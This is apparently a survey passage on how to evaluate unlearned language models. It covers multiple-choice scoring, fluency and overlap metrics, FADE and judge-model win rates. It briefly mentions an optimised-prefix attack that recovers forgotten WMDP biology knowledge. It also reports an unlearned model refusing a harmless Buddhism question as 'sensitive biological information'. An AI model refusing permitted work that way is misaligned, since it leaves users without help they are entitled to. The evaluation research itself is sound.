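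Ranking the option texts made the compressed model look undamaged because the original model also scored close to chance under that rule. An evaluator who changes the scoring rule should therefore check that the original model does well under the new one. Malik and colleagues also compare each score with the score from always giving the most common answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, that score is 62.7%, and both models matched it. Without this comparison, their equal scores would suggest that compression had done no harm.

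Text ranking can also be less sensitive to real differences between models. Wei and colleagues found that going from the 13-billion to the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 raised average accuracy by 14.4 points under letter ranking, but by only 3.4 points under length-adjusted text ranking. A test that shrinks differences this much could hide a substantial loss after unlearning.

Like letter ranking, it misses a drop in likelihood that all four options share. Reporting the likelihood of the correct answer, as *RA²* does, would reveal that drop.

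### Moving the options around

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, tested how WMDP scores change when the right answer moves from A to D. Their forgetting score, which is 100 minus accuracy, rose from 76.0 to 100 for GradDiff, so accuracy fell from 24% to zero with the same model and questions. Gradient ascent also reached 100. Liao and colleagues explain that these models produce nearly the same gibberish for every question, with a strong bias towards A, so they were right only when the correct answer was A.

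Shuffling the answer options exposed a broken model here, but the MMLU scores had already shown the damage, with both models at 26.9% and RMU at 57.1%. A model that always gives the same letter can't score much above 25%, so its MMLU score would not stay steady after this kind of collapse. On a retain evaluation, shuffling is more likely to catch a partial drift towards one answer position.

Reordering the answer options can show whether an altered model has learned which letter to pick rather than which answer is correct. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) searched for ways to change how a model runs its layers so that it would answer questions correctly. Many of the altered versions failed when the options were reordered, while the unmodified model's accuracy barely changed.

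Individual answers are much less stable than overall accuracy, even in undamaged models. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions and measured the share of questions on which a model's choice changed in at least one rotation. This flip rate was 20% for GPT-4.1 mini and 55% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A flip rate of 55% after unlearning therefore can't show damage unless it is compared with the original model's rate.

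Hanna and Feng also found that stability and accuracy can change independently. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote a free answer before seeing the options, its flip rate fell by 7.6 points with no clear change in accuracy. Unlearning might likewise make answers less stable without changing the score, but Hanna and Feng did not test unlearned models.

A stricter rule counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every rotation. Under this rule, the average accuracy of Vicuna-13B in Wei and colleagues' tests fell from 68.8% to 50.1%, and that of LLaMA-2-7B from 47.5% to 17.4%. The rule also gives evaluators more room at the bottom of the scale. With four options, a model that guesses afresh each time passes all four rotations with probability

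$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^4 \approx 0.4\%$$

and a model that always says "A" never does. The price is four predictions per question instead of one. Evaluators also have to set aside questions with options such as "all of the above", which stop making sense when they move. Hanna and Feng counted 78 questions with options of this kind in their sample.

Shuffling reveals nothing about writing. If the right letter always beats the other three but junk beats all four, the model passes every rotation.

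### Having the model write its answer

The evaluator can instead let the model write a response and extract the answer letter from it. This catches models whose first token is junk or whose answers are empty, as most answers were in Seo and Kim's experiment. But if a single letter is enough, the model can pass while writing almost nothing. Asking it to explain its reasoning first makes the test much harder to pass with broken text, although the scores are no longer comparable with those in earlier papers.

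Extraction can also confuse wrong answers with unreadable ones. Hanna and Feng therefore report accuracy twice, once over all questions and once over only those with a readable answer. Suppose an unlearned model gives 60 readable answers to 100 questions and gets 45 right. Its accuracy is 45% over all questions and 75% over those with readable answers. The gap shows that much of the loss comes from unreadable output, which the second figure alone would hide.

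The choice of format also affects tests of forgetting. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* describes an attack that puts an optimised string of tokens before each question to recover forgotten knowledge. With the attack, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions reached 53.9% when scored by letter ranking, but only 26.3% when the model had to write its answer.

Some tests that sound like writing tests don't require the model to write anything. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) includes a "free-form generation" experiment with 50 open-ended questions, but it measures the likelihood the model assigns to a reference answer. After unlearning with GradDiff, the average negative log-likelihood rose from 1.39 to 2.59, which is evidence that the model had become less likely to produce the targeted claims.

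### Taking the options away

The most thorough repair removes the options. The model writes its own answer to the question, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues call this answer matching.

They argue in part that the options reveal too much about the correct answer. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, and 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA. This shows that the options contain clues, but not that ordinary models rely on them. Without that training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

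They then compared several scoring methods on difficult MATH problems, where a program can check written answers exactly. The table shows how well each method agreed with the program's verdicts for Qwen2.5-7B. Scott's π corrects for agreement by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance.

| Scoring method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Ranking the option texts, with no options in the prompt | 0.07 |
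| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| The tested model marks each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| A 1.7-billion-parameter model matches the answer to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the answer to the reference | 0.98 |

In 85% of the errors in ordinary multiple choice, the model got credit for a question it could not answer in writing. Ranking the option texts did even worse, which is another reason to doubt that it can repair the test.

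For questions answered in words, two of the researchers graded responses from four strong models by hand. They kept 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond that were specific enough to answer without options. On these questions, recent matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. In a further comparison of 17 models, the rankings also changed. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B dropped considerably, while several GPT models moved up.

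In this comparison, matching cost no more to run than multiple choice, and with some matching models it cost less. But the models wrote out their reasoning in both formats, and wrote more when they had options to consider. In most unlearning papers, the model only ranks the answer letters, which requires no writing, so switching to matching would cost far more.

Removing the options also shrinks the test, because many questions make no sense without them. Dropping those questions eliminated more than half of the total and left a larger share of science and maths. When Wei and colleagues filtered MMLU in a similar way, 7,223 questions remained. LLaMA-2-Chat-13B scored 54.0% on them when it chose a letter, and 39.7% when it answered freely and GPT-4 picked the option closest to its answer. This second method can inflate the scores of damaged models, because a grader that has to pick one of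 four options will match even gibberish to the correct one about a quarter of the time. Comparing the response only with the correct answer brings the score for gibberish close to zero.

Chandak and colleagues' finding about clues in the options should also apply to unlearned models, which they did not study, because the clues are in the questions themselves. Zephyr scored 33 points above chance on MMLU before unlearning, and their classifier scored 14 points above chance from the options alone. An unlearned model could in principle use these clues to keep some of its score after losing the knowledge being tested.

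The close agreement with human graders is less certain to hold for unlearned models, because the answers in that study came from models that write well. A matching model should reject pure junk, but it might accept a correct phrase repeated a hundred times, since it checks whether the answer is right and not whether the text is well written. Most reference answers are also only a few words long, so an unlearned model could pass without being able to write a paragraph.

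## What can be measured in generated text without a judge?

Several measures can score an unlearned model's answers using only a formula or a small classifier, so they take little compute and always give the same text the same score. The oldest come from translation, summarisation and model editing. None of the measures can detect every kind of damage.

### Repetition

The most common check for looping text counts short sequences of words. A bigram is two consecutive words and a trigram is three. If $f(g)$ is the share of a text's $n$-word sequences that are equal to $g$, their entropy is

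$$H_n = -\sum_{g} f(g)\log_2 f(g)$$

The entropy is 0 when all the sequences are identical and $\log_2 N$ when all $N$ of them differ. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), a paper on changing single facts in a model, used a weighted average of the bigram and trigram entropies to monitor fluency. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, applied it to unlearned models, and *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) still does. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) gives the weights as 2/3 and 4/3, and its scores fit the mean of the two weighted terms:

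$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{3}H_2 + \frac{4}{3}H_3\right) = \frac{H_2 + 2H_3}{3}$$

The string "work work work work work work" has five bigrams, all the same, so $f = 1$ and $H_2 = -1\cdot\log_2 1 = 0$. Its trigram entropy is also 0, so its score is 0. The sentence "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water" has nine different bigrams and eight different trigrams, so its entropies are $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ and $\log_2 8 = 3$, and its score is 3.06.

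Published scores are usually in the hundreds, such as the 637 that Singh and colleagues report for the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. That figure must be the entropy multiplied by 100, because an entropy of 637 bits would require at least $2^{637}$ different sequences. A score of 637 therefore means 6.37 bits, the entropy of about 83 equally common sequences. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* reports entropy without the multiplication, with values of 5.36 and 6.09 for two undamaged models writing up to 100 tokens.

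The score depends heavily on length. These are the highest possible scores, for texts that never repeat a bigram or trigram:

| Length in words | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 119 |
| 10 | 306 |
| 50 | 559 |
| 100 | 662 |
| 200 | 763 |

Doubling the length of an answer adds about 100 points to its score. SimNPO's score of 101 on the historical facts would be consistent with answers of three or four words. Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions about a famous person, and the model's score fell from 705.8 to 588.1. Answers a little under half as long would be enough to explain the drop.

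The measure also ignores meaning. "Water than is ice because liquid dense it floats less" scores 306, the same as the unscrambled sentence. Random words can score higher than good prose, because good prose reuses phrases such as "of the". The measure also fails to detect long loops. A model that kept repeating the same 83-word paragraph would score about 637.

In experiments too, the repetition score rose or barely changed while the model did worse on other tests. When Jin and colleagues used DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct prefer invented descriptions of a person, the repetition score rose from 705.8 to 725.9, while the model's F1 score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 53.5 to 25.8. Steering the model's activations instead left the repetition score at 703.7 but lowered the TriviaQA score to 17.9 and the score on a reasoning test from 42.3 to 26.3.

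Human readers can notice losses in fluency that the score misses. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, two editing methods scored 621.9 and 621.4 on GPT-2 XL. Fifteen volunteers then compared texts from the two methods and found the first method's texts somewhat less fluent.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, reduce the dependence on length by counting single tokens and dividing by the highest possible entropy:

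$$\text{TE} = \frac{-\sum_i f(w_i)\log_2 f(w_i)}{\log_2 L}$$

Here $f(w_i)$ is the share of the text made up of token $w_i$, and $L$ is the number of tokens. A one-word loop scores 0 and a text of all-different tokens scores 1, whatever its length. The scrambled sentence still scores 1, and a one-token answer has no score because the denominator is zero.

Perplexity seems a natural way to catch word salad, since it rises when a text is hard to predict. For an answer $A$ to a question $Q$, *Decouple to Forget* (2026) computes it as

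$$\text{PPL}(A) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_t \log \pi_{\theta'}(a_t\,|\,a_{<t},Q)\right)$$

where $\pi_{\theta'}$ is the unlearned model itself. But loops are very easy to predict. If the model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.99, the perplexity is 1.01, close to the best possible value of 1. *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) accordingly treats perplexity as valid only when the output is reasonably diverse. Using a healthy model to compute it prevents a damaged model from approving its own junk, but doesn't solve the problem with loops, because healthy models also come to expect a repeated phrase to continue.

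### Overlap with a reference answer

Text can be varied and easy to predict and still not answer the question. Many benchmarks therefore compare it with a reference answer, usually by ROUGE-L. TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, does this, as does MUSE, which uses news articles and books. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, gives the formulas:

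$$P = \frac{|\text{LCS}(x,z)|}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{|\text{LCS}(x,z)|}{m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $x$ is the model's answer of $n$ words, $z$ the reference of $m$ words and LCS their longest common series. Most unlearning papers report the recall, $R$. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, choose it because it allows for slight differences in phrasing.

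Singh and colleagues score three answers against the reference "The capital of France is Paris." Their software treats "The" and "the" as different words, so the last column gives the scores with capitalization and punctuation ignored.

| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L recall | Ignoring capitals and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | Yes | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Of France, Paris is the capital. | Yes | 0.17 | 0.50 |
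| The capital of France is Marseille. | No | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The first answer shares "capital of France" with the reference, three words out of six. The third shares five words and gets only the important one wrong, yet it scores highest under both rules.

Recall also ignores anything the model adds. Yuan and colleagues asked a model unlearned with GradDiff where to find the Eiffel Tower. It replied that the tower is in Paris, France, and then began repeating the word "work". The reference is "Paris", so recall is still 1. $F_1$ would penalise the repetition, but it would also penalise a good answer. The eight-word sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, France" has a precision of 1/8 and an $F_1$ of 0.22.

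Singh and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with the verdicts of six human evaluators on 360 answers to forget-set questions, from models unlearned with various methods. ROUGE-L agreed poorly with the verdicts, even though the evaluators were unanimous on 96.7% of the answers. The evaluators could see a judge model's verdict when they gave their own, which may have made the judge look better than it was but doesn't explain why ROUGE-L did badly.

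The choice of measure can change which unlearning method seems to remove more knowledge, although the differences are small in the clearest example. On RWKU's original questions about famous people, Phi-3 Mini had a ROUGE score of 19.6 after DPO and 22.3 after NPO, so DPO seemed to have removed more. According to the judge, however, the model still answered 28.2% of the questions after DPO and 24.4% after NPO, so NPO seemed to have removed more. These percentages are consistent with a set of 131 questions, which would make the gap between them about five answers.

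*Learning What to Forget* makes the related criticism that ROUGE can reward generic or repetitive text that shares phrases with the reference. The paper relies mainly on a judge, but keeps ROUGE for comparison with earlier work and for choosing settings with little compute. A very low score on ordinary questions is still a useful warning, such as the 0.19 that *RA²* reported for NPO.

Yuan and colleagues also compare the meanings of answers from before and after unlearning. A small model, Sentence-BERT, turns each answer into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with negative values set to 0. The score falls when the later answer goes off topic or adds invented material. It probably won't fall much when one city replaces another, because the two sentences are about the same thing.

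### Whether the answer implies the reference

To check facts without demanding the same wording, Yuan and colleagues use a language-inference model, a classifier trained to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The entailment score is the share of answers that imply their reference:

$$\text{ES} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\,\text{answer}_i \Rightarrow \text{reference}_i\,\right]$$

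"Paris is the capital of France" should pass and the sentence about Marseille should fail. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) still uses this score, along with token entropy and cosine similarity.

The results don't seem to depend much on the classifier. Fan and colleagues scored answers to WMDP questions with a base-sized inference model, a larger one and GPT-4o-mini. RMU scored 16%, 17% and 12%, and the ranking of the twelve unlearning methods was the same with all three classifiers, apart from ties. Each prompt included two examples of short answers before the question, so that fewer answers would fail because of their format.

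On forget-set questions, refusals and broken text lower the entailment score just as forgetting does. Four of the twelve methods scored 0.00 with every grader. The example question that Fan and colleagues print includes four answer options, so a model that had only forgotten the answer could still guess correctly about a quarter of the time. If the other questions had the same format, a score of zero suggests refusal or broken text as well as lost knowledge.

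A model never trained on the forget set still has some word overlap with the true answers. Yuan and colleagues trained one on TOFU without the authors to be forgotten, and its answers about those authors had an average ROUGE-L recall of 0.41, because plausible guesses share many words with the truth. Even so, their summary score for forgetting rises as overlap, similarity and entailment fall, and it leaves out token entropy, their only measure designed to detect repetition.

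Collapse can also make a model look more secure. Fan and colleagues found that models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get forbidden answers) better than models unlearned with RMU. They suggest this may be because the first three methods left the models less able to write.

The same score is much easier to interpret on retain questions, because the model should still know the answer. Garbled text, refusals and wrong facts are all failures there, and a drop from the original model's score is bad whatever the cause. The score doesn't identify the cause, though, and a correct answer followed by endlessly repeating text might still pass. A correct answer can also fail if it is very short. "Paris" on its own doesn't strictly imply that Paris is the capital of France, and Fan and colleagues describe comparing the answer with the reference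 but don't mention the question.

### Likelihoods in both directions

Every measure that uses a reference answer depends on that answer being well chosen. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give an example of a misleading score in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*. TOFU's measure of forgetting compares models by the likelihoods they give to a fixed set of reworded answers, and its best value is 0. On one model, gradient ascent improved the score from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still reproduced answers from the forget set word for word.

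Their alternative, FADE, replaces the fixed answers with text that the models write themselves. It compares the unlearned model, $p_u$, with a retain-only model, $p_r$, which has the same training except for the forget set. For a prompt $c$,

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(x|c)}{p_u(x|c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x|c)}{p_r(x|c)}\right]$$

The first term is large when the unlearned model assigns low probability to the retain-only model's answers, and the second is large when the retain-only model assigns low probability to the unlearned model's answers. Both are 0 if the two models behave identically. Cho and colleagues estimate each term from 100 answers per question, sampled directly from the model's probabilities because methods that favour likely tokens would bias the result.

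The second term covers the blind spot of teacher forcing. Written out token by token, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{p_u(x_t\,|\,c,x_{<t})}{p_r(x_t\,|\,c,x_{<t})}\right]$$

The earlier tokens, $x_{<t}$, now come from the unlearned model instead of a person. If its answer goes wrong at the fortieth token, the score includes everything after the mistake. The first term alone would test the damaged model only on text from an undamaged one.

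Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU's invented authors and then used five methods to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. They also compared retain-only models trained with different random seeds to find the lowest FADE value that a method could realistically reach. No method came close to that value. DPO and NPO often levelled off far above it, and gradient ascent and GradDiff moved further away as unlearning continued. The fifth method, IHL, uses an inverted hinge loss to make the forget text less likely. Yet by TOFU's own measures, IHL looked nearly perfect at forgetting when 10% of the data was removed, and good at preserving the model's other abilities.

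The answers show what those measures missed. The question asks for the profession of an invented author's father. The numbers are negative log-likelihoods, so a higher number means a less likely answer. The last column is for the retain-only model's own top answer, "a professional videographer", which has a value of 1.2 under that model.

| Method | Example of its own answer | Scored by the unlearned model | Scored by the retain-only model | "A professional videographer", scored by the unlearned model |
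|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | "narratives" repeated | 100.5 | 152.0 | 1,856 |
| GradDiff | "and" repeated | 93.5 | 89.0 | 1,520 |
| NPO | gibberish about hairdressing | 232.0 | 420.0 | 25.1 |
| DPO | a polite refusal | 9.9 | 72.0 | 14.4 |
| IHL | "the" repeated | 20.4 | 89.0 | 181.6 |

GradDiff's row shows why FADE needs both directions. The retain-only model assigns the endless "and" a slightly higher probability than GradDiff does, so the second term barely reflects this answer, but the last column clearly shows the damage. NPO's gibberish, by contrast, shows up most clearly in the second term.

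The exact values should be read with caution. Gradient ascent gave the same answer in all 100 samples, so the negative log-likelihood should be near 0, but the paper reports 100.5 and doesn't explain the difference.

Researchers also disagree about what an unlearned model should imitate. FADE penalises DPO's refusal because a model that had never heard of the author would make something up. Yuan and colleagues consider that behaviour a fault and recommend that unlearned models avoid giving false information. GPT-4o judged that 74% of their retain-only model's answers about the missing authors were hallucinations. A high FADE value on the forget set can therefore mean that unlearning worked as planned, if the developer wanted refusals.

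The objection is much weaker for ordinary prompts, where the model isn't meant to change. Cho and colleagues note that FADE can also measure preserved ability on the retain set, although their main results concern the forget set. The original model could serve as the reference there, which would avoid training a retain-only model. That version still needs testing. It would also take a lot of computation, since drawing 100 samples per question from each of two models on 400 questions produces 80,000 answers.

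### Which measure detects which damage

The table applies to ordinary questions that the original model answered well. The perplexity and FADE entries also require an undamaged reference model. "Fluent nonsense" means grammatical text that doesn't answer the question. Most entries follow from the formulas and examples above, not from a controlled comparison.

| Measure | Loops | Garbled tokens | Fluent nonsense | Wrong facts | Terse or evasive answers |
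|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram and trigram entropy | Yes, if the loop is short | No | No | No | Short answers score low, like loops |
| Normalised token entropy | Yes, if the loop is short | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity | No, loops score well | Yes | Weakly | Weakly | No |
| ROUGE-L recall | Only if the answer is missing | Yes | Usually | Often misses them | Yes, but also penalises correct paraphrases |
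| Cosine similarity to the original answer | Usually | Usually | If it leaves the subject | Rarely | Partly |
| Entailment score | Only if the answer is missing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but may fail short correct answers |
| FADE | Yes, mainly through the first term | Yes | Yes | If the reference model finds them unlikely | Yes |

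## Can judge models be trusted to grade what remains?

None of the automatic text measures catches every kind of damage, so many researchers also use a judge model, a second language model that grades the answers. Judge models are good at checking a short factual answer against a reference, and they easily detect when a model's writing has collapsed. Their grades deserve much less trust when the differences in quality are small, because most experiments use too few prompts to measure such differences and most published checks of judge models don't test whether they can detect them.

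### Four tasks for a judge

| Task | What the judge receives | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Question, reference answer, model's answer | Yes or no |
| Gibberish detection | Model's answer | Clean or garbled, or a probability |
| Pairwise comparison | Question, one answer from each model | 1 to 10 for each answer, then win, tie or loss |
| Aspect grading | Question, model's answer | 0 to 10 for each aspect |

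Singh and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge correctness. It checks that the answer contains every key piece of information, especially names, dates and numbers. To measure retained knowledge, they ask 100 held-out questions in seven wordings each and average the 700 verdicts. In the revised version of their paper, their method JensUn lowers this average from 60.1% to 56.0%. The standard error of the 56.0% figure is 1.9 points if all 700 answers are independent, and 5.0 points if the seven wordings of a question always succeed or fail together, so the drop could be noise.

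*Learning What to Forget* reports the share of the original model's score that was lost:

$$\text{RD} = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{J}{J_{\text{orig}}}\right)$$

Here $J$ and $J_{\text{orig}}$ are the average judge scores of the unlearned and original models on retain questions. The paper sets negative losses to zero because it attributes most of them to judge noise. But averaging the results then makes noise look like damage. If unlearning did no harm and the measured loss varied around zero with standard deviation $s$, the average reported loss would be about $0.4s$.

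A judge that grades only correctness doesn't distinguish an ordinary mistake from broken text. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* asked which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger", which is L. A model unlearned with PDU replied that E appears twice, which is true but doesn't answer the question. A model unlearned with RMU repeated the word "Answer". The judge would mark both replies wrong, although only the RMU model's reply is broken text.

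Counting broken answers separately also shows where the damage is. Singh and colleagues examined JensUn's answers to 400 retain questions, each asked in ten wordings. Of the 4,000 answers, 3.4% resembled refusals and 0.8% were degenerate repetitions of words from the refusal. Such answers made up 0.5% of those on space missions and 9.0% of those on topics close to the Cod Wars.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads the original model's answer and the unlearned model's answer to the same everyday request. Singh and colleagues ask for one overall score per answer, based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. *Learning What to Forget* uses a similar prompt with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The prompt labels the answers "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2" and doesn't mention unlearning, so the judge isn't told which model wrote which answer.

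### How much a win rate can show

If the unlearned model has $W$ wins, $T$ ties and $L$ losses against the original, its win rate is

$$\text{WR} = \frac{W+\tfrac{1}{2}T}{W+T+L}$$

With $n$ prompts, of which a share $t$ end in ties, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{WR}(1-\text{WR})-t/4}{n}}$$

It is largest when the win rate is 0.5 and there are no ties:

| Prompts | Largest 95% interval |
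|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.098 |
| 300 | ±0.057 |
| 1,000 | ±0.031 |
| 2,400 | ±0.020 |

Ties narrow the interval, but even if half of 300 comparisons are ties, it is ±0.040, which is too wide to distinguish 0.48 from 0.50.

Singh and colleagues report win rates for the same models on 300 prompts and on 100. NPO scored 0.27 on the larger set and 0.20 on the smaller one, GradDiff scored 0.22 and 0.18, and JensUn scored 0.48 and 0.49. Sampling error alone could explain these differences. The win rates for NPO and GradDiff are clearly low on both sets, but 100 prompts are too few to tell which of the two ranks higher.

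Cut-offs can make small differences look more important than they are. *Learning What to Forget* marks a win rate below 0.45 as a material loss. All its win rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that it used 100 prompts. In that case, an undamaged model would fall below the cut-off up to about 16% of the time. On one benchmark, the paper marks a win rate of 0.43 as damage but not one of 0.46, although the difference is well within sampling error.

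A win rate near 0.5 can also hide occasional collapse. Suppose an unlearned model garbles a share $g$ of its answers, losing every one of those comparisons, and otherwise writes as well as the original. Its expected win rate is

$$\text{WR} = \frac{1-g}{2}$$

A model that garbles 4% of its answers would have a win rate of 0.48. With 300 prompts and no ties, the interval around 0.48 extends down to about 0.42, which is roughly the win rate of a model that garbles 15% of its answers. Counting the garbled answers directly is much more precise. If 12 of the 300 were garbled, the standard error of that 4% would be only 1.1 points, and the original model would probably have produced almost none. So a gibberish check adds information even when an evaluator already has a win rate for the same answers.

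Win rates also ignore the size of each loss. A model scores 0 if its answers are always slightly worse than the original model's, the same as if it produced only junk. Option-likelihood scores have a similar problem because they depend only on how the model ranks the options. The judge has already scored both answers from 1 to 10, so evaluators could report the average difference in scores without running it again.

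Singh and colleagues leave reasoning and truthfulness tests out of their main evaluation, arguing that the win rate already covers both abilities. Their supplementary results give grounds to doubt that it covers reasoning. The table shows results for Phi-3 Mini after it unlearned ten famous people.

| Phi-3 Mini | Win rate | Big-Bench-Hard (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 37.6% |
| GradDiff | 0.42 | 7.3% |
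| DPO | 0.20 | 31.6% |

The judge rated GradDiff's everyday answers far above DPO's, even though GradDiff had lost most of its reasoning score and DPO had kept most of its own. A judge can only grade the abilities that the prompts require, and everyday instructions probably include few problems as hard as those in Big-Bench-Hard.

### Separate grades for separate aspects

Liao and colleagues have DeepSeek-reasoner grade six aspects of an unlearned model's answers. For questions the model should refuse, the judge grades whether the answer avoids the forgotten content, refuses clearly and offers a useful alternative. The other three aspects concern retained ability. Readability covers grammar and fluency, specificity covers how directly and fully the answer addresses the question, and logic covers coherence and factual accuracy. The judge gives a short reason and a score for each aspect.

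The table shows the retention grades for written answers to MMLU questions after models unlearned WMDP's biology material. TRU, the paper's own method, trains the model to reason about whether a question falls within the forgotten subject before it refuses. The last column gives ordinary MMLU accuracy where the paper reports it.

| Zephyr-7B | Readability | Specificity | Logic | Average | MMLU accuracy |
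|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.53 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 4.21 | |
| RMU | 7.15 | 6.42 | 5.86 | 6.48 | 57.1% |
| TRU | 7.13 | 2.56 | 2.88 | 4.19 | 45.8% |
| TRU without reasoning | 7.53 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 2.87 | |
| GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 26.9% |

Separate grades can help identify the kind of damage. GradDiff scored zero on everything because its text was broken. The version of TRU trained without reasoning wrote fluently but hardly ever answered the question. When asked about a term from Tendai Buddhism, it declined, citing "sensitive biological information about pathogens". On readability alone, this version would have ranked first in the table.

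Averaging the three grades hides some of this. TRU's average is almost the same as the original model's, but its specificity fell by about a quarter and its logic by about a fifth, while its readability rose. Its MMLU accuracy also suggests a real loss compared with the 58.1% that Li and colleagues measured for the original Zephyr.

RMU's grades are harder to explain. Its MMLU accuracy is about a point below the original model's, but the judge graded its written answers much higher than the original's on all three aspects. RMU isn't designed to improve a model's answers, so the difference may come from their length or format. The paper also reports 57.1% MMLU accuracy for RMU after unlearning cybersecurity, but the judge gave those answers only 4.02 for readability, compared with 7.15 after unlearning biology. Something other than the knowledge MMLU tests clearly has a large effect on these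 grades.

The grades are even less informative when the original model does badly. On retain questions about books, from the MUSE benchmark, the original model scored 2.33 for readability, 0.76 for specificity and 0.67 for logic. The model unlearned with gradient ascent scored higher on all three. This doesn't show that gradient ascent did no harm, because the original model's grades were already too low to fall much further.

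The judge also has no reference answer here, so it has to judge from its own knowledge whether an answer is right. This probably makes its grades less reliable, as it did for DeepSeek-V3 in Chandak and colleagues' test on maths problems.

### What the validation studies tested

The strongest evidence for judge models is about grading correctness. In Singh and colleagues' study of 360 answers, the judge closely matched the six human evaluators, although they could see its verdicts.

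*Learning What to Forget* compared GPT-5.4-mini's grades with human labels on 440 answers and found about 96% agreement. The judge accepted 8 answers that people had marked wrong and rejected 7 that they had marked right, so its errors nearly cancel in an average score.

Fan and colleagues compared their three automatic graders only with one another. The graders' close agreement suggests that the ranking of methods doesn't depend on one grader, but all three could still make the same mistake.

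All three studies used forget-set questions, which a successfully unlearned model mostly gets wrong. It should get most retain questions right, so the rate at which the judge rejects correct answers matters more there. Overall agreement doesn't measure that rate. If 220 of the 440 answers were correct, 7 wrongful rejections would be a rate of about 3%. If only 44 were correct, the rate would be 16%, enough to turn a true retain accuracy of 60% into a reported accuracy of about 50%. Comparing the unlearned model with the original removes much of this error, but only if the judge rejects correct answers from both at the same rate.

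Judges seem to reject junk reliably. In Singh and colleagues' forgetting test, a question counts as remembered if the judge accepts at least one of about 30 answers to it. The model unlearned with gradient ascent and the one unlearned with JensUn both scored 0% on 100 questions, so the judge accepted none of the roughly 3,000 answers from each. But these answers were mostly junk or variants of "No idea", which are easy to reject.

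A correct answer that turns into a loop is harder to grade. Singh and colleagues limit answers in this experiment to 50 tokens, which cuts off most of what might follow a short correct answer. The yes-or-no score would then show that the model can still produce the fact, but not whether it can finish a longer response properly.

The judge sometimes fails to give a verdict. In Singh and colleagues' experiments on famous people, about 1.2% of retain verdicts were missing because the judge returned something other than yes or no, or because the request to it failed. The researchers removed the affected questions, about 1.5% of the set. The effect must be small at that rate, but in general, removing failed cases could favour a damaged model if its garbled answers cause the failures.

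None of these checks tests whether people would agree with the judge about which of two everyday answers is better. Testing this would require human evaluators to compare answers from the original and unlearned models without seeing the judge's scores. The comparison should include slightly damaged models, since almost any judge can recognise severe damage, such as an answer that repeats the word "and" a hundred times.

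### Order, length, style and version

Results in *Learning What to Forget* show why win rates need a control. The paper reports win rates for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained on TOFU's invented authors, after unlearning with different methods and forget sets. The unlearned model's win rate was above 0.5 in 21 of 25 cases, which, taken at face value, would mean that unlearning usually made the model better at everyday requests.

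The paper suggests high win rates could reflect real improvements, side effects of the training or judge noise, and doesn't treat them as a problem. Singh and colleagues argue instead that an ideal win rate is close to 0.5, because unlearning isn't expected to improve a model. Both positions depend on 0.5 being the right baseline, but both papers assign the original model that value by definition instead of measuring it.

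A judge model may favor whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. If it picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, an undamaged model would have a win rate of 0.60 if its answers always came first and 0.40 if they always came second. Hiding the models' names doesn't help, because the positions remain. Singh and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore the order, but it may not comply.

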